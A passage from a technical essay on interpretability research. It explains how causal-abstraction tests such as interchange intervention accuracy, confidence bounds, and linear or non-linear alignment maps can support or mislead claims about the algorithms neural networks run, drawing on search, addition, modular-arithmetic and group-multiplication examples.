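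They concluded that a middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs, so they let the causal model vary with the input. A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and activates a different set of variables for each group. In their illustration, the network starts by adding the first two numbers if the first number is at most 3, and the last two if it is 4, 5 or 6. If it is larger, the model contains only the total and leaves the intermediate steps unspecified.

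This last option makes it easy to get a perfect score by claiming nothing, so Pîslar and colleagues also report a hypothesis's strength, the share of inputs for which it specifies intermediate steps. In the 85% example, we could apply the search algorithm to every input, with a strength of 100% and an IIA of 85%. We could instead apply it only to shallow inputs, those whose goal is within three moves, with a strength of about 84% and an IIA of 100%. The 84% figure holds if base and source are drawn independently from the same inputs, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70.

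To form the groups, Pîslar and colleagues test every pair of inputs in both directions under each candidate model. They rank the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed and add them to a group one by one as long as the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold. They then assign the largest group to its candidate model and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs.

They tried this on the addition task and on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (X and not Y)". In layer 10 of the network trained on logic, no single candidate they compared covered more than about half the inputs at an IIA of 100%, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. On addition, combining models also increased the strength when the required IIA was high.

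When the required IIA was lowered to 80% on the logic task, every candidate covered all 64 inputs by itself. That threshold was too lenient to distinguish the candidates, which is a reason not to be impressed by a score of 85% on a task with two possible answers.

The method has two weaknesses for our purposes. It chooses the groups according to which swaps succeeded, so a group may be just a list of inputs that happened to work. It also scores swaps only within a group. If the base and source belong to different groups, the copied variable has no value in the source run, and the combined model makes no useful prediction.

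### Splitting the inputs by which swaps work

Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap succeeded, so a single failed swap kept two examples out of the same set. Pîslar and colleagues consider this "too rigid". In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) relax this requirement and then check whether the resulting groups follow a pattern.

One method keeps only inputs that the network answers correctly and links two inputs if the swaps between them succeed in both directions. It then searches for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links are present. Finally, it trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the boundary between the groups is not just an accident of the sample.

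This would distinguish our two networks without anyone having to guess that depth matters. Of 1,000 inputs to the network that searches to depth three, about 840 are shallow, and every swap among them succeeds. For the network with scattered errors, if each swap succeeds independently with a probability of 85%, two inputs are linked with a probability of 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. The largest group with no failed swaps would then typically contain fewer than 30 of the 1,000 inputs.

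Li and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2-small, trained to compute "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are simple comparisons. At one location, the IIA for the final answer was about 78%. The method split the inputs by whether "P and Q" is true. When it is false, the answer is R, so a location that holds only R passes every swap within that group. If P, Q and R are each true half the time and the location holds exactly R, we calculate that the IIA for the final answer across all inputs should be about 81%, close to the observed score. So a location that matches one variable almost perfectly can look like a mediocre match for another.

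When they added "P and Q" to the causal model as a separate variable, they found that variable at a later position with near-perfect accuracy. Repeating the procedure on a weaker signal for it separated P from Q. These steps recovered the full causal model and showed that the network doesn't use the equivalent formula "(P or R) and (Q or R)".

In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answered questions about a list of ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer through the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Selecting new inputs by these positions gave an IIA of 90%, and selecting them with a classifier that used features of the model's activations raised it to 98%. Something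 other than position therefore seems to affect where the hypothesis holds.

The third experiment, on the benchmark RAVEL, has a result that is easier to misread. Li and colleagues looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B that held the language spoken in a city, separately from the city's country, continent and time zone. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Li and colleagues conclude that the part fails to represent language in general. The 98% doesn't show that it represents English or Spanish either, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, and a part with no effect would also pass. High IIA on a group of mazes that all have the same correct first move could be misleading in the same way.

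Li and colleagues note that the method needs a candidate causal model to start from, and that they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. With several interacting variables, small errors may add up and leave no large group of inputs where the hypothesis holds. This could be a serious problem for value maps, which have an entry for every place.

### Confidence bounds on IIA

So far we have treated the scores as exact, but researchers usually test only a sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an average over two stated distributions, one for the base inputs and one for the interventions, and asks how precisely a sample determines it. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the true IIA lies within

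√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed score with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 4.3 percentage points, so an observed 85% means roughly 81% to 89%.

The formula doesn't hold if a researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. A confidence sequence still holds, because it gives a range after every test such that, with probability 1 − δ, all the ranges contain the true value. The simplest version replaces δ in the formula with 6δ/(π²n²), which adds up to δ over all n. This widens the margin after 1,000 tests from 4.3 points to 9.5.

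Researchers also tend to concentrate on tests that they expect to fail. Suppose the tester of our depth-three network draws half of the sources from the original distribution and half only from inputs with distant goals. The first half of the tests has an expected score of 85% and the second half 50%, so the plain average drops to 67.5%, although the network hasn't changed. Asiaee corrects for this by giving each result the weight

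w = probability of the intervention under the original distribution / probability with which the tester chose it.

Here, results with nearby source goals get a weight of 2 and results with distant ones get a weight of about 0.28. The expected weighted average is again 85%. The tester can change the selection after every result, as long as some fixed share of the interventions still comes from the original distribution, which keeps the weights from becoming too large. The proof also requires the base inputs to remain random, so it doesn't cover a tester who also picks difficult base inputs.

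The simple margins are often much wider than necessary. Asiaee also uses confidence sequences that become narrower when the results vary little. In one experiment, he kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer of a digit classifier and tested whether the smaller network responded to swaps as the original did. With the narrower sequences, he needed 64 tests to establish an IIA of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 with the simple ones. Choosing tests adaptively raised the 64 to 131. In a separate comparison, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests to show that a poor match was below 70%, compared with 88 for random sampling. Adaptive testing didn't reduce the number of tests needed for the estimate in these experiments, though it can help to find particular failures.

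The choice of interventions mattered far more than the margins. The smaller network had an IIA of 99% when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct for their own distributions, so a score means little unless the researcher states how they chose the swaps.

Reporting the best of many alignments also requires a correction. The simplest is to divide δ by the number of alignments tried. With 220 ways of assigning three steps to twelve layers, this increases the fixed-sample margin after 1,000 tests from 4.3 to 6.7 percentage points.

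Asiaee states that none of this shows whether the abstraction captures the right causal structure. Even if we ran enough tests to establish that the IIA lies between 84.9% and 85.1%, we could still not know which of the two networks in the table we have.

### A network that searches only near the goal

Suppose a network searches when the goal is near and otherwise moves to the neighbour closest to the goal in a straight line. A first round of tests suggests that it switches methods when the goal is three moves away. The researcher then fixes this boundary and runs 700 new shallow tests and 300 new deep ones, using swaps that should change the answer. All the shallow tests and 150 of the deep ones succeed. With 95% confidence that both bounds hold, the shallow IIA is at least 99.4% and the deep IIA is between 41% and 59%.

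We can describe this network with a combined causal model that uses a distance map for near goals and the straight-line rule for far ones. The deep tests alone don't establish the straight-line rule, since many other rules would match the search half the time. To test it, the researcher can change the positions of places on maps with distant goals, without changing the roads, and check whether the network's move changes as the rule predicts.

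The combined model must also specify how the network switches between the two methods. The network may search for three steps and use the heuristic if the start still has no distance, or the switch may depend on the input, such as how far apart the start and goal are on the page. These possibilities predict different results for a swap between a near map and a far one. We can distinguish them using the map with seven places, where the distances are 2 at A and 3 at B, if B lies closer to G in a straight line. We copy the finished search state from that map, including the distance of 3 at S, into a run on the map with C–D in place of C–G, where the goal is four moves away. The network then compares the copied distances and moves to A if the search state controls the switch, but ignores them and moves to B if the input does. The two grouping methods would not have tested this, because they only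 count swaps within a group.

If the network moves to A in this and similar tests, and the straight-line rule passes its own tests, the evidence would support a claim like this one:

> On maps drawn from the test distribution, with the goal at most three moves from the start, the network stores each place's distance to the goal and moves to the neighbour with the lowest distance. At least 99.4% of swaps that should change the move have the predicted effect (with 95% confidence that both this bound and the one for distant goals hold). If the search state contains no distance for the start, the network instead moves to the neighbour closest to the goal in a straight line.

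The claim is about distances rather than value iteration, because swapping finished distances can't show how the network computed them. If the network also passed the separating tests on shallow maps, the researcher could name the algorithm but would still have to state the three-move limit. Even then, "The network runs value iteration with 85% accuracy" would be wrong, because it implies that the network searches for distant goals and sometimes makes mistakes, when it doesn't search for them at all.

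## Can a flexible enough alignment make any network appear to run any algorithm?

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before it came up for neural networks. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam defended the view that a physical system runs a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that each physical change matches a step. He later argued that by this standard any ordinary object runs every finite program. John Searle suggested that the wall behind him would be running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in it has the right structure.

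Such a mapping is easy to construct, even for a rock warming in the sun. The rock passes through 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees. If we label these temperatures "G", "C and E", "A and D" and "S and B", the rock has gone through every frontier of a backward breadth-first search on the map with seven places. But we can't tell from the labels what the rock would have done if C had been missing from the frontier at 21 degrees.

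The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those in the computation. Geiger and colleagues see causal abstraction as a more precise version of this reply. The rock fails their standard because it has no part that we could change to remove C from the frontier. They still have to say which mappings between parts and variables to allow, which for a neural network means which alignment maps to allow. They warn that lax rules could admit too many claims about what a system represents.

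### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The result covers interchange interventions, including those that copy values from runs with earlier swaps. It depends on five assumptions:

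- We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text, digital images and finite maps.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations makes the later layers give that output.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each algorithm variable its own unit, in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer.
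- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always meet the second assumption, if rounding is ignored. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

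Suppose a network answers questions about the seven-place map from a lookup table, and we want to claim that one coordinate of a layer holds A's distance. Following the proof, we first give new coordinates to every activation vector that a real input produces, so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. There are enough real numbers to do this for any countable set of inputs. With two coordinates, the base map's vector might become (0.31, 0.77), and that of the source map, which has C–D in place of C–G, might become (0.58, 0.12). A's distance is 2 on the base map and 4 on the source map, so we let 0.31 stand for 2 and 0.58 for 4.

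Swapping the first coordinate gives (0.58, 0.77). No real input has these coordinates, so we can choose which activations they turn back into. We can also tell from them which two inputs went into the swap, and so work out that value iteration would compare 4 at A with 3 at B and move to B. We then choose activations from which the later layers output B. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and the proof shows that there are always unused ones left. Once we do this for every pair of inputs, every swap has the predicted result. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and then extends the map to all other activations.

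The alignment map has become a lookup table for the results of swaps. We filled it in by running value iteration ourselves, without examining how the network finds its answers.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. To test whether they could find one, Sutter and colleagues ran distributed alignment search with an invertible neural network in place of the usual rotation.

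The first experiment reused the task with two pairs of objects. With rotations, IIA for the two equality variables fell substantially in the third layer of a trained network, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the variables there in a usable form. With the more flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, copying half of the re-described coordinates in the middle layer. Only the two largest models learned the task in training, yet models of every size reached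 an IIA of 100% with random weights.

These models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The scores are possible because a swap between two different sentences usually creates activations that neither sentence produces, and the map can send these to the right answer even if the model's ordinary answers are wrong.

As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient for a near-perfect IIA. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, but maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. So we can learn something about the network from how complex a map must be to reach a given score, even when the score alone is uninformative.

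The test sentences in these experiments were new, but they reused names from the sentences used to fit the maps. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for fitting and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The perfect scores on the untrained model therefore seem to depend on using the same names for fitting and testing.

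The flexible map also failed to match one algorithm on the first task. For the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, its IIA stayed near 50%. Its IIA on the training examples was over 99% when there were only 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. The trained network produced very similar activations for inputs that agreed on both equalities, which probably made the objects' identities hard to recover. So in practice, a map of limited size can't match every algorithm to every network.

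### Restricting the map to linear functions

The proof needs to choose the result of each swap separately, and a linear map doesn't allow this. For a rotation, the swap formula given earlier simplifies to

h_new = h_b + P(h_s − h_b),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen coordinates. Once we have chosen P, the result for every pair of inputs is determined. A rotation of 16 units has 120 adjustable numbers, too few to store separate results for a million swaps.

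The restriction makes sense only if the network stores its variables in a form that a linear map can separate, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose a network stores the distances of A and B as one point in a plane. The point's distance from the origin is A's distance, and its angle is B's distance times 30 degrees. If A's distance is 2 and B's is 3, the point is (0, 2). If A's distance is 4 and B's is 1, it is (3.46, 2). Copying A's distance from the second point to the first should give (0, 4), but copying a single coordinate cannot produce that result, however the axes are rotated. A test limited to rotations would therefore miss a value map that the network has. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of non-linear codes in real networks, including language models that arrange numbers along a helix.

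Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables, but if we allow any map, we can find variables that aren't there. They know of no principled way to choose a point in between. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and never settled it. For the sentence task, Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because the linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy, but they say they can't justify this formally. The linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

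Even a tiny non-linear map can change the account of what a system computes. Geiger and colleagues give an example with the two-pairs task. One system stores whether each pair matches, as B1 and B2, and compares them. A second system has no variable for B2. It stores B1 and the final answer, which it computes directly from the four inputs. We can translate the second system exactly into the first, because B2 is true just when B1 equals the answer. But changing B1 while keeping B2 fixed then means changing both stored values in the second system. Whether the second system "has" a variable for the second pair depends on whether we accept that combined change as an intervention on one variable.

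### The dispute over patching subspaces

Linear maps can mislead in a different way. Suppose a network compares the distances of A and B and stores an activation m, which is 0.5 if A is nearer and −0.5 if B is. The network moves to A if m + s is positive and to B if the sum is negative, where s is another activation that is 0 on every ordinary input. A third activation, d, is 1 if A is nearer and −1 if B is, but no later layer uses it.

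Someone who doesn't know about m tests whether the pair (d, s) holds the result of the comparison. The pair is (1, 0) on a base input where A is nearer and (−1, 0) on a source input where B is nearer. Copying only d or only s from the source doesn't change the move. But copying the component along the diagonal between d and s changes the base pair to (0, −1), so m + s becomes −0.5 and the network moves to B. The reverse swap works too, and swaps between inputs with the same answer change nothing. The IIA is therefore 100%, even though the network never uses d or s to choose a move in ordinary runs.

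Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described results of this kind in 2023 and called them interpretability illusions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Makelov and colleagues consider such a swap unfaithful because it relies on a direction that later layers ignore, while Wu and colleagues answer that a genuine variable can also lie partly along ignored directions.

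The earlier network with inputs p and q supports Wu's point. Its output depends only on H1 + H2, so changes in H1 − H2 have no effect. Changing p from 0 to 1 raises the sum by 1.28 and the difference by 0.60. Even the correct swap for p therefore moves the activations partly in a direction that the output ignores.

We can tell the two examples apart by copying only the component that the output depends on. In the network with p and q, this component is H1 + H2, which varies with p in ordinary runs. Copying it from (1, 1) to (0, 1) gives "true", as predicted. In the network with d and s, it is s, which never varies, so copying it has no effect. The diagonal swap also produces a value of s that no real input produces. Grant and colleagues recommend measuring this kind of departure.

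### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues show that a similar problem can arise even when both directions are active in ordinary runs. An alignment map can combine a direction that separates inputs by some feature with an unrelated direction that steers the output, so that a change in the feature appears to cause a change in the output. They call this combination a parasite feature.

Their first theorem is about invertible linear maps. When we swap a single coordinate, such a map changes the activations to

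h_new = h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w.

The term in angle brackets is the difference between the source run and the other run along r, and the swap adds that amount along w. With a rotation, r and w must be the same, but a general linear map lets them differ, so the swap can read the feature along one direction and use the result to push the output along another.

This could produce a false frontier. Suppose an activation d is within 0.1 of 1 if the input map contains the road C–G and within 0.1 of −1 if it doesn't. A separate activation s forces the move to A when it is above 2 and to B when it is below −2. On ordinary inputs, s stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and other activations determine the move. We choose a linear map that adds twice the difference in d (source minus base) to s. If the base has the road and the source doesn't, s falls by at least 3.6 and the network moves to B. If both have the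 road, s changes by at most 0.4, which is too little to change the move.

A backward breadth-first search responds in the same way when we remove C from its first frontier, because it then reaches S only through B. The network could be finding its moves with a lookup table, and d records only a fact about the input. Someone who ran these swaps would still conclude that the network stores whether C is in the frontier.

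The theorem gives a range of strengths for which the trick works. If the two directions are perpendicular, the strength λ (2 in this example) must satisfy

(largest ordinary size of s + steering threshold) / (2 × smallest size of d) < λ < gap / spread.

The gap is the shortest distance from an ordinary value of s to a steering threshold, and the spread is the largest difference in d between inputs of the same class. The lower limit, about 1.4 here, ensures that a change of class moves s far enough, and the upper limit, about 7.5, keeps swaps within a class from doing so. The algorithm must also predict the network's ordinary answers, since swapping an input with itself changes nothing. The theorem's stated assumptions omit this condition.

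Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, but its conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify the difference it copies. In the example, every value of d would have to be more than 2.5 away from zero.

For their first case study, they chose an algorithm that no competent speaker of English uses. It gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, so "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are". Their alignment map was a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, one of which they swapped. In Pythia-1b, a language model that handles real agreement well, they found a coordinate that appeared to carry this rule. Swapping it between sentences about men and women strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap changed the relative odds of the two verb forms by a factor of about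 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT2-medium, plain rotations did as well as the more flexible map, so restricting the map to rotations does not fully protect against spurious alignments.

Sutter and colleagues' second case study is more worrying because it tests for a variable that researchers might well expect to find, the carried one in addition. When adding 27 and 64, we carry a one to the tens because the ones digits sum to 11. When adding 18 and 11, we carry nothing. If a model stores the carry as a variable, copying its value from the second problem to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such problems right, but earlier researchers couldn't find a carry variable in it with rotations. Sutter and colleagues could produce the predicted changes with the slightly more flexible map.

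They then used the same method to look for variables that make no sense, such as a carry that changes the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9 instead of by 10. The method found a coordinate for each of these, and at least 96.6% of swaps had the intended result. No sensible method of addition changes the sum by 7 because there is a one to carry, so the success with 10 is poor evidence of a carry variable. Removing the two coordinates from the model also barely affected its addition, lowering accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. This doesn't prove that the model ignores them, since other parts can compensate for a loss. The model could also store the carry in a non-linear form that the experiment missed.

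Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs to see what the maps had picked out. In both case studies, the inputs were separated along one diagonal, and the outputs changed along the other. For ordinary agreement, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. This is a helpful diagnostic, but the definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, not perpendicular, and the paper doesn't formally define causal independence.

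### How much does generalisation help?

Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about which mappings to accept are best studied through generalisation and prediction. This gives us a good reason to reject the lookup table in the proof. We had to run value iteration on each pair of inputs before we could fill in the result of the swap, so the finished map can't predict a swap we left out. The experiment with new names also supports their view, because it separated the trained model from the untrained one when the original test had not.

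Parasite features are harder to rule out by testing on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues also used sentences that described food or entertainment in positive or negative terms. They fitted a map that made the topic control whether Llama-3.1-8B judged the sentiment positive or negative, then tested the map on nouns and adjectives not used to fit it. The swaps still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. Both the topic direction and the sentiment direction generalise to new words, so a false connection between them does too. New inputs can expose memorised swaps, but detecting a parasite requires cases where the proposed algorithm and the false connection predict different results.

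### Safeguards for a claimed frontier or value map

The first check is to run the same procedure on the untrained control described earlier, with the same kind of map and the same number of training swaps. If the procedure finds A's distance in the untrained network with a similar IIA, the result for the trained network is no evidence of a value map. But this control may miss parasites, because an untrained network may not have learned a direction that steers moves. We could add a second control, a network trained to pick the neighbour with the most roads. That network chooses moves, but its training doesn't require distances to the goal, so finding a complete value map in it would count against the method.

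Researchers should also keep the alignment map simple and report how IIA changes as they make it more complex. For a value map, they can limit the alignment map's input as well as its shape. A message-passing network has a separate vector for each place, so researchers can apply the same small alignment map to each vector separately. Such a map can't combine A's vector with C's to calculate a distance that the network hasn't calculated. Information about the road C–G takes two rounds to reach A, so an alignment map that appears to find the road's effect in A's vector after one round must be wrong. For a frontier, the alignment map should likewise determine C's membership from C's vector alone, using the same rule as for every other place. An alignment map applied to a whole layer of a transformer has no such limits and could work out the frontier from the roads.

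Held-out interventions should include new kinds of swaps as well as new pairs of inputs. If we fit the map on swaps of one distance at a time, we can test it by copying two distances from different sources. We can also test a prediction that we didn't use for fitting. For example, if we fitted the map using only the final move, we can check the second frontier, where removing C from the first frontier should also keep A out. The parasite in our example would steer the move to B but leave A in the second frontier, if the network has one. For a value map, we would check the entries after the next sweep as well as the move.

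New place names and larger maps are a good first test of generalisation, but changing the traveller's starting place is more informative. Suppose B is next to both S and T and is the best move from each. Raising B's distance should send a traveller at S to A and a traveller at T to another neighbour, F. A direction that always pushes the move towards A would pass the test at S but fail at T. For a frontier, we could keep the same swap and change the roads beyond C, so that removing C has a different effect on the answer.

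Finally, we can repeat the carry experiment by looking for a variable that shouldn't be there. In the finished value map for the seven places, E's distance has no effect on the choice at S. We can try to fit an alignment of the same kind that makes E's distance control that choice. If this works as well as the alignment for A's distance, a high IIA for A is very little evidence about whether the network uses a value map.

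## If two algorithms both pass, does the network run one of them rather than the other?

Even if we choose a simple alignment map and it passes the checks against false matches, the network could still pass every test we have run for two different algorithms.

If one algorithm is a coarser description of the other, both can be true of the same network, so we don't have to choose between them. For example, a network that runs Bellman-Ford also runs the one-bit search.

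Two algorithms are real rivals if they predict different outputs for some intervention that we would allow but haven't tried. At most one of them is right about that intervention.

### Counting the rules that fit

In a backward breadth-first search, a place joins the frontier if the search hasn't reached it yet and at least one of the places its roads lead to is in the frontier. For a place with three roads, this rule depends on four yes-or-no values: whether the search has reached the place, and whether each of its three neighbours is in the frontier. The rule must give an answer for each of the 2^4 = 16 possible combinations.

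Suppose our tests cover only 11 of the 16 cases. We never see an unreached place with all three neighbours in the frontier (one case), or an already reached place with two or three neighbours in the frontier (four cases). A rule can give either answer in each of the five untested cases, so 2^5 = 32 rules fit everything we observed.

Most of these rules are strange, but one would be easy for a network to learn, because a single ReLU unit can compute it. This rule counts a place's neighbours in the frontier, subtracts 1 if the search has already reached the place, and adds the place to the frontier if the result is positive.

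| Place already reached? | Neighbours in the frontier | Breadth-first search | Subtraction rule | Tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 0 | Stays out | Stays out | Yes |
| No | 1 or 2 | Joins | Joins | Yes |
| No | 3 | Joins | Joins | No |
| Yes | 0 or 1 | Stays out | Stays out | Yes |
| Yes | 2 or 3 | Stays out | Joins | No |

These two rules differ only in the last row, and they are rivals because a map or a swap could easily produce that row. If no map or swap we allow could produce it, the rules would agree on everything the claim covers.

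Every untested case doubles the number of rules that fit. A rule that reads ten yes-or-no values has 1,024 cases. If we test 1,000 of them, 2^24 rules, or about 17 million, still fit.

### Counting explanations in small networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1.

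They first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 smaller circuits that still gave all the right answers. They then listed every way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, an average of 536 per circuit. A reading only had to fit the activations in ordinary runs, so these numbers don't measure how many algorithms would pass a test that swaps activations between runs.

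Méloux and colleagues' other approach is closer to causal abstraction. They took two algorithms for the task and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. They count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. The difference in location matters if we want to know where a variable is, but less if we only want to know which algorithm the network runs.

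For another network trained on the same task, they tried 56 formulas and found matches for four, which amount to two distinct algorithms, a short one and a longer one. One formula has variables for "A or B" and "not both", and requires each to be true. Another has variables for "neither" and "both", and requires each to be false. These are the same variables with true and false swapped, so the two formulas agree on every intervention. The other two formulas form a similar pair.

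The longer algorithm stores "neither" and "A or B" as separate variables and checks both, so it is a distinct alternative to the short one. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0) but copy in the value of the "A or B" neuron from a run on (1, 0). The short algorithm predicts "true". The longer one predicts "false", because its "neither" variable is still true. The published list matches the same neuron with "A or B" (or its opposite) in both algorithms. But the network can produce only one output after this swap, so both matches cannot have an IIA of 100% as the paper defines it. Either the search used a looser criterion than the definition or the list contains a mistake, and the other counts may be too high as well.

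The general pattern probably doesn't depend on this detail. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of matches, but only up to about four gates.

### A valid abstraction that names the wrong cause

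Restricting the inputs can hide a rival algorithm altogether. Imagine a network that copies input X1 into X3 and input X2 into X4, then outputs X3, so the output depends only on X1. Now suppose we allow only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Someone proposes a three-variable algorithm in which Y1 determines Y2 and Y2 determines the output. They match Y1 with X2, which is the wrong input, and Y2 with X3. The algorithm gives the right output on both allowed inputs. If we set Y2 to 1 on the input (0, 0), the algorithm outputs 1, and so does the network when we set X3 to 1. Every other allowed intervention works too, so this is a valid causal abstraction, even though it identifies X2 as the source of the output. On the input (1, 0), which is not allowed, the algorithm outputs 0 but the network outputs 1.

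The same thing could happen with search. If every map shows the goal in red, "search backwards from the goal" and "search backwards from the red place" will pass the same tests. If we restricted the claim to maps with red goals, all its predictions would be right, but we still wouldn't know which of the two algorithms the network runs. To find out, we have to include maps in which some other place is red.

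### The dispute over modular addition

Researchers have had this kind of dispute about networks that learned modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. On a clock with 59 hours, 50 + 20 = 11. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies have repeatedly found that these networks arrange the numbers in a circle. Researchers disagreed about how the networks use that circle.

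Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two accounts, the Clock and the Pizza, that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had given of two versions of a small transformer. In both accounts, each number a has an angle θ_a = 360° × f × a / 59, where f is a whole number. In the Clock, attention produces the point on the circle at the angle θ_a + θ_b. In the Pizza, it simply adds the points for a and b, which gives

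(cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b).

The length of this sum is 2 × |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|. It is 2 when a and b are equal, but with f = 1 it falls to about 0.05 when they are 29 apart. The Clock's point always has length 1, so the accounts differ on whether the strength of the signal depends on how far apart a and b are.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked this in hundreds of trained networks and found that it does in both versions. They also plotted activations from one of the original Clock networks and one of the original Pizza networks. In both, these activations filled a disc, as the Pizza account predicts, instead of lying on a circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

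This is good evidence against the Clock account of the first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also claim that both versions run the same algorithm, but their evidence for this is weaker because it consists of the shapes of activations in ordinary runs. Another type of network receives the two numbers side by side, and its activations keep a separate circle for each number. Adding the two circles' coordinates gives the Pizza's disc, so they put all the networks in one family. The networks still differ for our purposes, because we can swap a and leave b alone when the circles are separate, but no rotation of the disc separates a from b.

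*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more general description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, you can identify any whole number from 0 to 14 by its remainders when divided by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number is 8. The paper proposes that networks in every architecture it covers do something similar, using approximate versions of the groups of numbers that share a remainder. If so, the Clock and the Pizza were competing accounts of the details of one broader method.

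### The dispute over group multiplication

A related task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead emphasised neurons whose activations stay nearly constant across sets of rearrangements called cosets. One coset contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to the third place. On this account, each neuron helps test whether the answer is in a particular coset.

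Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described individual neurons correctly without fully explaining how the neurons work together. In their account, the network learns a small set of vectors that every rearrangement only permutes, and it has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors. This account combines the two earlier observations and explains why networks learn some kinds of matrices more often than others of the same size. One kind needs only 5 vectors and so 25 neurons, while another needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

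Interventions had not shown which account was right. The coset paper had used several to support its account, but Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated those interventions on a network for which that account could not be true. So they turned each account into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying all the pairs, which should be possible if the account captures how the network works.

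Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The program based on their own account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and gave no guarantee for about half. The program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network. They warn that this is not strong evidence against the coset account, because turning an account into a program can involve assumptions that are too pessimistic.

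Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the new, more detailed account, for instance because they lacked neurons for some of the pairs. The two older observations held for every network that Wu and colleagues examined, while the new account held for only about half. So these networks do not all run the detailed algorithm, even though they have the same architecture and learned the same task.

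### When are two algorithms the same?

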